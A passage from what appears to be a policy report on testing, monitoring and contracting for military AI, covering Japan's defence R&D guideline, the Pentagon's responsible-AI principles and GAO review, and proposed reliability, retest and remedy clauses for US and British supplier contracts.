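The duty to monitor shows why methods matter. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, and notes that the directive requires staff to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate". For the ranking tool, no rate is obviously appropriate. With 92% of important reports in the top 200, the tool leaves about 1.6 of each day's 20 among the 1,800 that nobody reads closely. The analyst who reads 100 of those at random can expect to find

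100 × 1.6 / 1,800 ≈ 0.09

missed reports a day, or about one every eleven days. If the tool deteriorated and missed twice as many, the analyst would find one every five or six days. Over 90 days that is a difference between about 8 and 16. A team that raised the alarm at 14 would seldom do so by mistake, but it would have only about a three-in-four chance of noticing the change within those three months. By then the tool would have buried nearly 300 important reports.

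The team relied on this daily sample as the safeguard when it lowered its rating from major to moderate. It did everything the directive requires, but the check is still too weak. A better method would be to mix in old reports that experts know to be important, perhaps 50 a day, and count how many reach the top 200. The team could have a useful answer within a week, although old reports would not reveal problems with new subjects.

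*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, offers another method. Researchers had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 topics. They compared its answers with human labels and across eight configurations, and ran the same task five times without changing anything. The headquarters could likewise rank one day's reports five times with the same settings. If 20 of the top 200 changed from run to run, chance would partly determine which warnings the analysts read, and the team could measure that before any soldier depended on the tool.

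### Japan's guideline for defence research

Japan chose a narrower rule with a simpler test for risk. On 6 June 2025, Defence Minister Nakatani announced a guideline to manage risk in the ministry's research and development and to let companies know what to expect if they take part (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani*, 2025). The *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025) applies to equipment that uses machine learning, mainly prototypes, from the first concept to the end of development.

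Officials classify each project by whether the AI's output affects a function with destructive capability. If it does not, the project is low-risk and the office that runs it does its own assessment. The ranking tool would probably count as low-risk, since it only changes the order in which analysts read. The loitering munition described earlier plainly would not, because it searches a marked area and dives on the first missile launcher it recognises.

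The munition would first face a legal and policy review, before the project starts. Reviewers, including legal experts, ask whether the concept

- avoids unnecessary suffering;
- distinguishes military targets from civilians and attacks only the former;
- includes measures to prevent attacks whose harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain;
- allows for precautions from the choice of target to the attack itself;
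- leaves room for an appropriate level of human judgement within a responsible chain of command.

The reviewers must also confirm that the project is not a lethal autonomous weapon that operates "completely without human involvement". The munition might pass, because a commander sets the search area and an operator can call off the attack while the radio works. But the guideline defines "appropriate level" no more precisely than the Pentagon's directive does, so the reviewers would have to decide whether the munition passes. If they find the project ineligible, the ministry cancels it.

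If the munition passes, it becomes a high-risk project and gets a technical review at several milestones, such as before design approval, testing and operation. The ministry's AI specialists conduct the reviews and consult outside experts where necessary. They check seven areas: human responsibility, operators' understanding, fairness, transparency, reliability, safety and compliance with the law. Under reliability, for instance, they ask whether testers use a variety of metrics and whether developers considered from an early stage data that simulate real operations. The guideline sets no pass marks. An appendix suggests software from the Pentagon's toolkit for responsible AI, including a program that detects when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. For low-risk projects, the project teams do their own checks in the same seven areas.

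The guideline is less binding than this procedure might suggest. It says project staff "should comply with" it, but allows them flexibility in designing each project and provides for case-by-case treatment of projects already under way. It leaves the details of the reviews to separate rules and specifies no penalty for skipping one. The ministry's power to cancel a project gives the legal review most of its force, because a company that wants development money has good reason to cooperate.

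Japan's approach differs from Britain's mainly in what triggers outside review. The British trigger is the level of ethical risk that remains after safeguards, and it applies to nearly all AI throughout its life. Japan's applies only during research and development, and depends on whether the AI could affect a weapon's destructive function. That is much easier to determine and leaves less room for a project team's optimism to influence the result. Every Japanese project that meets this criterion is reviewed from outside the project office before it starts, while a British weapon project might avoid review by the ministry's central bodies if its own organisation rated the remaining risk as moderate.

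But Japan's question does not cover tools that can do harm without being connected to a weapon. A Japanese team could assess the ranking tool without outside review even if a whole brigade relied on it for warnings, whereas JSP 936 would require the team to refer the tool to a ministry-wide body if it rated the risk as major. Japan's reviews also stop when development ends and the units that use the equipment take over the risk. The British duty to monitor and retest continues after that. If a unit retrained a munition in service, JSP 936 would require new tests, but Japan's reviews would not cover the change.

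## Responsible-AI principles and what became of them

Britain's directive and much of the Pentagon's AI policy each grew out of five ethical principles. The Pentagon adopted its principles in February 2020, then built a programme called Responsible AI to put them into practice. By 2026 the programme was short of staff and had finished little more than half of its plan, and a new secretary had redefined "responsible". The principles have had more effect where officials copied them into binding rules.

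### The five principles of 2020

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, spent 15 months developing the principles, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*. They apply to all the department's AI, in and out of combat:

- Responsible: staff exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
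- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: relevant staff have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and of how to develop and operate it, including through transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: AI has "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
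- Governable: AI does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be switched off if it misbehaves.

The "Reliable" principle comes closest to a test requirement. It calls for AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, which a general-purpose model that three million people can ask almost anything does not have. Taken literally, the principle would require the Pentagon to approve such a model for particular tasks, such as summarising intelligence reports, and test it on each one.

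### Turning "traceable" into a test

"Traceable" is much harder to test as written, because it is mostly about what staff understand, regardless of whether they can reconstruct an error. An international software standard, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines traceability as something a tester can measure, the "degree" to which people can establish relationships between items such as requirements and tests.

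*A Common Language for Responsible AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended that the Pentagon borrow most of its responsible-AI terms from NIST, the US standards agency. It advised keeping "responsible" and "traceable", which it considered unique to the department's mission. The Pentagon therefore has to produce its own precise definition of "traceable".

Suppose a tester has to decide whether the vehicle finder is traceable. Each part of the principle needs an addition.

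| Wording | What it leaves open | A version the finder could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Relevant personnel" | Which people | Analysts, the officer who approves the finder, and an investigator from outside the programme |
| "Appropriate understanding" | Of what, and how well | Each analyst correctly sorts at least 18 of 20 clips into those inside and outside the operating envelope |
| Auditable "data sources" | Who may look, and how soon | The investigator can open the training data for any fielded version within two days |
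| "Documentation" | For which outputs, and for how long | For any detection in the past two years, the unit can produce the video, model version, confidence score, analyst's actions, test results and approval |

The tester could then run a drill. The investigator gets 46 past detections, chosen at random so that the unit cannot prepare them, and has two days to trace each one. A trace succeeds if every record turns up and a rerun of the saved video gives the same label and nearly the same score. If the unit's records were good enough for only 90% of detections, the chance of at most one failure in 46 would be

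0.90^46 + 46 × 0.10 × 0.90^45 ≈ 0.048.

If no more than one trace failed, the air force could therefore be 95% confident that investigators can trace at least 90% of the finder's detections. It might want a higher figure for detections that led to strikes.

Some systems would fail to meet the principles because of their training data alone. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO in a survey that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics.

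Passing the drill would not prove that anyone had made good decisions. *From Traceability to Justifiability* points out that a traced record does not show whether an action was justified. An investigator might trace a mistaken strike to an officer who approved the finder for use in snow without seeing test results from snow. Someone would still have to decide whether the approval was reasonable and what should follow.

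### From six tenets to 64 tasks

In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense set out how to put the principles into practice. The memo, from the Department of Defense (2021), listed six "foundational tenets":

1. governance, with clear policies and oversight;
2. trust among troops, through training and a test framework that includes real-time monitoring and user feedback;
3. tools and policies for every stage of buying and using AI;
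4. responsible AI as part of the formal requirements for new systems;
5. cooperation with allies, companies and universities;
6. a trained workforce.

The fourth tenet matters most for assurance, because testers check a system against its requirements. If the requirements for the vehicle finder do not mention record-keeping, a programme can pass every test without keeping records.

The memo also created a Responsible AI Working Council, with members from the services, the independent test office, the inspector general and other offices. The council had 150 days, until 23 October 2021, to write a final implementation plan. The plan, known as the Pathway, came out in June 2022, about eight months late, and contained 64 tasks, or "lines of effort".

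Under the Pathway, CDAO writes guidance and policy, while the services and other parts of the department carry out the tasks assigned to them. According to GAO, they must also find their own staff and resources. The services are well placed to do the work because they know their own systems, but CDAO then depends on other organisations' priorities to complete a plan it is supposed to lead.

The department planned to complete 56% of the tasks by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks were still incomplete. The department had therefore completed about 55%, just short of its 2024 target. To meet the 2026 target, it would have had to complete another 19 by the end of September.

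The percentage is also a poor measure of whether the programme works. GAO found that CDAO tracked completed tasks but had no metrics for the implementation of Responsible AI. A task to produce a testing guide counts as complete even if no tester uses it. CDAO could instead have counted the fielded systems that had a test report for their current version, which would have shown whether the reliability principle was having any effect.

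### GAO's review of October 2026

GAO published its review of the programme, GAO-27-107837, on 14 October 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* reports that CDAO officials thought the true number of AI uses was probably higher than the 378 reported by February 2026, and that they were still seeking information. Without a complete count, the office cannot know what share of AI uses meet the principles.

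Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the services, Special Operations Command and two intelligence agencies, about one use of AI each. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or had begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities. The answers about the systems themselves were weaker. Four respondents reported that their system had no requirements matching the tenets. Four had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs after deployment. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where some of the most consequential uses are likely to be.

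GAO warned that these results do not describe the whole department. Even if it had picked the ten cases at random, a result of four out of ten would mean the true share could be from about 12% to 74% of all uses. But the survey shows that an organisation can have an oversight body and still use a system that has no matching requirements for that body to enforce.

The Working Council, one of the programme's central bodies, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance system and had trouble learning what others did. The council has resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it meets,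 and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026, the division had filled three. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring that followed CDAO's move in August 2025. CDAO's head had reported to the deputy secretary until then, but now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering. In a memo, the deputy secretary linked this change to a White House directive to "drive AI adoption", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The under secretary also runs the board that can waive the department's internal test rules.

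GAO recommended that CDAO define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI. One of these was to set a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. The department partly agreed with it, planned to finish labelling the relevant jobs by September 2026, and told GAO that it needed more money to do everything GAO had asked.

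The Pentagon said in an email that it agreed with both new recommendations. EconoTimes reported later in October that both were still open and that GAO had set no completion date. A charter should be easy to write, but agreeing to address staffing needs commits the department to much less, especially since its own officials did not expect to hire anyone soon. GAO cannot compel the department to act, so any pressure would have to come from Congress.

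### The redefinition of January 2026

Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy memo for the Department of War has a section on "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", where he promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The section does not mention the five principles. Instead, the memo sets two conditions for the models the department uses.

One is objectivity, which means that models must not have ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". CDAO had 90 days, until 9 April, to establish benchmarks for this, which were to be a primary criterion for buying models. The other is freedom from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The memo gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, and this demand led to a dispute with Anthropic.

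Objectivity overlaps with the older principles. A summarising tool that plays down civilian deaths caused by one side but not the other is biased under either definition. A tester could check for this by swapping the two sides in 500 reports and counting how often the summary's emphasis changes. But a tool could pass that test and still omit a warning from one report in fifty, and the memo does not settle whether this omission counts against a model's objectivity. The benchmark would also be almost irrelevant to the vehicle finder, because its boxes have no political slant.

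The department also has a fair point about usage limits, because a model that refuses a lawful request during an attack has failed its users, whatever the supplier's reasons. Testers should count such refusals. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the memo as covering safety systems built into a model as well as contract terms. Some may also prevent mistakes that no commander wants. Removing these safety systems changes the model, so it ought to trigger new tests, but the memo does not require any.

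Legal scholars have criticised the change. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), an article in a government-contracts journal, argues that the memo departs from the department's earlier approach of assuring AI throughout its life and turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". It objects that the memo makes objectivity a primary criterion without giving contracting officers a way to judge it. It also warns that "any lawful use" terms shift risk management to the government just as retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that buys AI. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes that government policy is dismantling the governance infrastructure that could have dealt with such questions.

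The memo did not repeal the principles, and nine months later GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. But the memo ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with it, and it changed what buyers have most reason to care about. For example, a contracting officer might have to choose between two summarising tools. One does better on the objectivity benchmark, and its supplier delivers new versions within 30 days. The other omits half as many warnings. The memo's primary criteria favour the first tool, unless CDAO's benchmark also counts omissions.

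The department's reason is that AI is a race in which moving too slowly is riskier than using imperfect models. Supporters of the original principles also wanted to win that race. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* presented the principles as a response to the need for a competitive advantage in AI. The Pathway stated that trust would overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre in 2020, believed that the country that successfully implemented AI principles would lead in AI for many years.

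The two sides therefore disagree about whether assurance slows adoption or speeds it up. It probably does both, depending on what it involves. Waiting three months for a signature delays the vehicle finder without making it more trustworthy. Telling analysts that it finds 98% of vehicles in the desert but only 30% in snow lets them rely on it in the desert and ignore it in snow. Neither side has offered much evidence. The memo gives no figures for delays caused by testing, and the Responsible AI programme had no metrics that could show whether it was speeding up adoption.

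### NATO, the Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Governments have also agreed on principles internationally. In October 2021, NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the Pentagon's principles. In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The same month, the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). South Korea and Spain hosted the next two.

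| Document | Who supports it | What it asks on testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | All NATO members | Testing and assurance for defined uses, over a system's whole life | NATO or the member itself |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Rigorous testing for defined uses, over the whole life; checks that self-learning systems keep their critical safety features | Each state, for itself |
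| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | No specific tests | Nobody |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Further discussion of test protocols | Nobody |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | Robust testing and risk assessments | Nobody |

NATO comes closest to an outside check. Its reliability principle mentions certification procedures, and in 2023 a NATO review board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI. But the principle allows national procedures as well as NATO's, so a member can comply by certifying its own systems.

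The Political Declaration is more demanding than the REAIM documents. A state that follows it would test the vehicle finder for each defined use and ensure that its own defence staff can audit the data sources and documentation. Supporters also undertake to release appropriate information about how they are implementing the declaration, but each decides what is appropriate. The declaration lists legal reviews as one way to ensure that forces use AI lawfully, but few states are known to review new weapons, and a state can endorse the declaration without showing that it conducts such reviews.

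Support for REAIM fell as its documents became more concrete, though that may be partly coincidence, because American policy had also changed. The United States supported the documents agreed in The Hague and Seoul but declined to sign in Spain, less than a month after Hegseth's memo. For testing, the loss of support is mostly symbolic, since neither earlier document required anyone to run a test. The summits may still have helped officials from smaller forces learn what to ask suppliers, though that is hard to measure.

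### Where the principles gained force

The clearest achievement of the 2020 principles is their inclusion in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense copied all five into the 2023 version and required AI in such weapons to be consistent with them. Senior reviewers must consider whether it is before development and again before fielding, so a weapon without a well-defined use could in theory fail review. The 2024 manual on operational tests also requires programmes to document how a system meets the principles. Outside the Pentagon, NATO and the Political Declaration use much of the same language on testing, and Japan's guideline recommends software from the Pentagon's Responsible AI toolkit.

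Some of this would have happened without the principles. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required realistic tests for autonomous weapons and referred to "appropriate levels" of human judgment, long before the principle of responsibility used similar words.

Copying a principle into a binding rule doesn't make it clearer. The 2023 directive repeats the definition of "traceable" almost word for word, including "appropriate understanding". But it adds that weapons must use technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit, a requirement an investigator could check. It also requires weapons to be consistent with the Pathway, a plan that was only about 55% complete three years later.

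The directive's order to write testable requirements for the principles could solve this problem. The directive also requires CDAO to set policy on how to demonstrate that an AI-enabled system adheres to the principles. The tracing drill with 46 detections is the kind of requirement this could produce. Much of the work would probably fall to the Responsible AI Division, where seven of the ten posts were vacant.

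The principles could also lose the force they have gained, because the president ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026 and the department could drop them from the new text. Section 1533, however, requires a check on ethical principles in the new framework for assessing AI models, and removing that check would take another act of Congress. CDAO's team still decides what a system must do to pass it.

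## What a contract can enforce against a supplier

The directives and principles described so far bind officials. A company that sells the Pentagon a model owes it only what their agreement and general law require, so the company has to pass a test, keep logs or announce a change only if the contract requires it. American AI contracts are gaining several new duties, but most concern security or the government's freedom to use a model, and few concern how well the model works.

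### From a demand to a remedy

A contract for the vehicle finder needs a specification that states in measurable terms what the finder must do, and an acceptance test that checks whether it does. Under an ordinary US procurement contract, the government can reject a product that fails, make the supplier fix it at the supplier's expense, or keep it at a lower price. It can generally withhold payment until the product passes.

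Once the government accepts a product, it usually loses the right to reject it for faults it could have found earlier, though not for hidden defects or fraud. A warranty restores some protection by obliging the supplier to fix faults that appear within, say, two years. With a learned model, the parties have to agree on what counts as a fault, because no model is right every time. One missed lorry would hardly be a breach, but a fall in recall in the desert from 0.98 to 0.90 might be.

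The air force also needs a contractual right to evidence. Under the Pentagon's usual rules, its rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it, and for commercial software it normally takes the licence that other customers get. Investigators can see training data, or logs on the supplier's servers, only if the contract provides for it. The contract also has to require notice of changes, because a supplier that hosts the finder could otherwise replace version 14 with version 15 without telling the testers.

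If the supplier still fails to deliver, the government can terminate the contract for default and charge the supplier the extra cost of a replacement. It can also terminate for convenience, without alleging fault, but it must pay for the work done and the cost of stopping. Or it can pause the work, as the Defense Innovation Unit did with L3Harris after the drone-boat collision. All these remedies become harder to use as forces come to depend on a product, since an air force with no other vehicle finder would be left without one if it cancelled the contract.

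### Rewriting "the model shall be reliable"

Suppose a $10 million draft contract for the finder requires only that "the model shall be reliable". The air force complains that the finder does badly in snow, and the supplier replies that it does well on average. Both claims are true, and the contract does not settle the dispute. A version that a tester could apply might read as follows.

1. **Metric.** Recall, at the confidence setting used in the field. A box counts as a detection only if it closely fits the vehicle, as measured by scoring code attached to the contract.
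2. **Test set.** Footage of 400 vehicles in each of four terrains (desert, snow, forest and city), filmed on separate passes, which the government chooses and the supplier never sees.
3. **Threshold.** At least 371 of the 400 vehicles in every terrain, with no more than two false alarms per hour.
4. **Retest trigger.** The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its settings or the software that prepares the video. A changed version enters service only after passing the whole test on fresh footage.
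5. **Remedy.** The government withholds $2 million until the finder passes. The supplier has 60 days to correct a failure at its own cost. After a second failure, the government may accept the finder for the terrains where it passed, at a lower price, or terminate for default.

The limit on false alarms matters because a finder that drew boxes everywhere would have excellent recall. The figure of 371 comes from the air force's wish for a true recall of at least 0.90. A finder with exactly that recall would detect 360 of 400 vehicles on average, with a standard deviation of

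√(400 × 0.90 × 0.10) = 6,

and would reach 371 by luck only about 4% of the time in any one terrain.

This protects the air force but leaves the supplier with the risk that a good finder fails by chance. A finder with a true recall of 0.93 is better than the air force requires, yet it would reach 371 in all four terrains only about 15% of the time. A finder with a true recall of 0.95 would do so more than 90% of the time. Lowering the mark to 360 would shift the risk to the air force, since a finder with a true recall of only 0.88 would then pass in a given terrain about one time in eight. Neither mark is inherently correct, but the parties should know who carries the risk before they agree on a price.

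Suppose the finder detects 391 vehicles in the desert, 376 in the forest, 373 in the city and 352 in snow. Its average recall is 0.93, but it fails the test because of its result in snow. After the supplier retrains it, it detects 374 vehicles in snow but only 368 in the desert on the second test. If the clause had required a retest only in snow, the air force would have paid in full for a finder that had become worse in the desert.

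The clause still doesn't cover what analysts do with the boxes. A supplier would be reluctant to guarantee that, and the air force would have to test it separately.

### Other transaction agreements

The Pentagon can also buy AI through "other transactions", agreements that Congress permits for research, prototypes and follow-on production. They are exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, and from many procurement statutes. The standard clauses on inspection, data rights and termination apply only if the parties include them. Vincent notes that in 2025 the Pentagon signed deals with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The OpenAI deal was an other transaction for a prototype.

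The air force could include the whole reliability clause in such an agreement, and it might get better access to training data than under the standard terms. A company that would reject the government's usual accounting rules might also be willing to sign. But if an official forgets to ask for logs or notice of changes, no standard clause will require the supplier to provide them.

Prototype agreements need to define success carefully. When a company wins one in competition and completes it successfully, the Pentagon can award that company the production work without a new competition. The prototype's success criteria may therefore serve as the acceptance test for a much larger purchase. Pentagon guidance also lets officials declare success based on an unexpectedly favourable result, a far looser standard than 371 out of 400.

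These agreements are likely to become more common because Hegseth made them a default choice on the Pentagon's software pathway in March 2025. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls his methods of buying new technology "faster but riskier".

### The new obligations in US contracts

Three recent measures bring AI obligations into American defence contracts. (The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause, which also concerns freedom of use, led to the dispute with Anthropic.)

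| Measure | Main concern | What it would require of a supplier | Sanction it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 | Security | Protection against theft, tampering and poisoned data | None |
| October 2026 guidance on "truth-seeking" and neutrality | Performance, but only the truthfulness and neutrality of answers | Documents about the model and its use | Termination for default, under the White House memo it applies |
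| NSPM-11, on control by suppliers | The government's freedom of use, and partly security | No power to disable a fielded system or alter it without approval | Termination for a "pattern of conduct" |

**Section 1513.** The secretary of defense must develop a security framework for AI and then change the defence procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers source code, model weights, training data and the software used to judge whether a model is trustworthy. Including that software is sensible, because an intruder who altered the air force's scoring code could make a bad finder pass. The rules must be stricter where theft or tampering could do more harm. The section applies to companies with a "contract or other agreement", so it appears to cover other transactions too.

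It may be years before any of this binds a supplier. Congress set no deadline for the framework or the rules, only for a status update, which was due on 16 June 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). The framework must build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which the Pentagon uses to check contractors' security. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC, due that November, because of concerns about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). Contractors still assess their own security under the first phase (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026).

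The Pentagon's memo of 20 October describes compliance with the president's two principles for language models as mandatory. Harper reports that it comes with three templates: one for choosing which documents to request, one for the solicitation and one for the contract. Units may adapt all three to the purchase and its risks.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which applies across the government, requires every supplier of a language model to provide its acceptable-use policy, user guidance, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary card for the model, system or data. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, the standing instructions given to the model, or the kinds of output its filters block. The memo advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

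"Truth-seeking" includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete, which matters a good deal to a planner who reads summaries of intelligence reports. A contracting officer could make this testable by requiring the summariser to flag the missing dates in at least 190 of 200 reports that lack them. But the memo calls for documents and sets no minimum score, so a supplier could submit every document even if its summariser rarely flags gaps.

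The memo is firmer about remedies, advising agencies to state in the contract that the requirements are material to payment. Agencies can then terminate the contract for default if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. But the memo exempts national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and for command and control, and only encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. The requirements would therefore apply to a tool that summarises routine personnel files, but probably not to one used at a combat headquarters. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

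NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

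The White House text refers to the "capability" to do these things, so a supplier's promise not to do them may not be enough. If the summariser runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can switch it off even if the contract forbids it. To meet the demand literally, the Pentagon would probably need a copy of the summariser on computers it controls and the final say over every update.

Although the rule is mainly about freedom of use, it could help with assurance. If the supplier cannot change a version without approval, testers can test that version and investigators can later find it. But a supplier who discovers that someone could plant hidden instructions in reports could not repair the model until an official agreed. A contract could solve this by approving emergency repairs in advance and requiring a retest within days. The memorandum requires approval of material changes but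 does not expressly require a retest of each one, and it does not define "materially".

### Ending contracts over a "pattern of conduct"

NSPM-11 also orders the secretary of defense and other agency heads to direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the provision as a rule against companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Its wording could also cover a company that repeatedly delivers unreliable models, because reliability is one of the memo's policies.

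The memorandum does not define a pattern or give the company a hearing. It allows termination for default or for convenience, "to the maximum extent permissible by law". Termination for default normally requires a breach of the contract being terminated. If a company has displeased the government elsewhere but is delivering a vehicle finder that passes every test, the air force would probably have to terminate for convenience and pay the costs. Buyers can avoid this in new contracts by making the policies contract terms.

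An agency head may create a process for exceptions where national security makes the relationship necessary. Each waiver can last up to a year and may cover, for example, urgent operations, testing or the exchange of threat intelligence. The agency must reduce the risks and supervise the supplier more closely. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers. The memorandum does not require a report to Congress or specify whether an agency can renew a waiver.

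### When a supplier lies about compliance

The US False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. The government can recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties. Private citizens can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives a company's staff a reason to report fraud.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts company, had Army and Air Force contracts that required a standard set of cybersecurity controls. Contractors score their own implementation of these controls on a scale from −203 to 110. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told it that the real score was −142. The company did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

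MORSECORP admitted these facts and settled in 2025 for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first settlement under the act based on a defence contractor's failure to update its score promptly. The company had not necessarily lied in 2021, and much of the case concerned what it did after learning its correct score.

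Two cases from 2026 were similar. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110 before government assessors gave it −170, according to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026). ILC, an aerospace firm, agreed to pay $13 million without admitting liability, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026). ILC's former director of cybersecurity brought the case and will receive $2.35 million.

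The act depends heavily on such insiders, but their right to sue is in dispute. Most district courts have rejected the argument that private suits under the act are unconstitutional. However, Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) notes that one judge in Florida accepted it and that three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question.

### No settled case over AI performance

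No comparable settlement or judgment over the performance of a military AI system appears to be public. Fina and Suzor described such cases as still to come in *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025), and O'Melveny also expects the government to use the False Claims Act against AI developers in *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026). In *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (November 2026), Federal News Network asked whether a company had exaggerated its ability to predict world events, but that is a journalist's question, not a legal finding.

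The closest precedent may be a settlement with Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA. The National Law Review reported that the company settled for $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. By analogy, a supplier that lied about the test results of a vehicle-detection system might be liable even if no mistaken strike had followed.

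Fina and Suzor explain why such a case would be hard to win. The government would have to show that a statement about the model was false, that the company knew this or recklessly ignored it, and that the falsehood mattered to payment. The company could blame an analyst's judgement for the harm, or argue that the error had emerged by itself. It could also point out that the government knew the model would sometimes be wrong and paid anyway. The version of the model at issue might no longer exist by the time of the trial.

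The cybersecurity cases were easier because the contracts used a numerical scale, and another assessor could check the score. A precise performance clause would give AI contracts something similar. If a supplier certified that its finder had detected 371 vehicles in snow when its own records showed 352, the claim would be plainly false, whereas "the model is reliable" would be hard to prove a lie. The contract could also state that the result was material to payment and require the supplier to keep every version it delivered. The act would still punish only dishonesty, so a supplier that honestly reported 352 would face only the remedies in the contract.

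### Proposals for British contracts

In Britain, too, access to a supplier's data depends on the contract. CSIS found in 2026 that the Ministry of Defence's standard intellectual property terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover training data or model weights. Contracting officers have to write terms for these in each purchase, and they have had less time to do so since the ministry opened a three-month fast track for software and AI in April 2026.

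The proposals would give officers standard clauses for each kind of AI asset. Above a threshold, suppliers would have to deposit their training data, weights and settings with a neutral third party, so that the ministry could recover them if the supplier failed or refused access. They would also have to observe a minimum notice period before withdrawing or materially changing a service, help the ministry move to another provider, and disclose which outside models and components they use. The clauses would protect the ministry's freedom of use, as NSPM-11 aims to do for American agencies, but would cover a supplier's bankruptcy as well as its refusal to cooperate.

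Other proposals would require each stage of a fast-lane contract to produce evidence in proportion to the risk, and would include money in the contract for monitoring and retraining after delivery. The parties would agree in advance what should prompt a decision to retrain, such as falling accuracy or incident reports, and name the person who decides.

CSIS also wants faster approval for routine updates, including retraining on new data from the same kind of operation. This is a reasonable way to avoid months of paperwork, but the retraining for snow that made the vehicle finder fail in the desert would probably count as routine. Even routine updates should therefore have to pass the original test again, which a computer could run overnight.

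### Do strict clauses keep new suppliers out?

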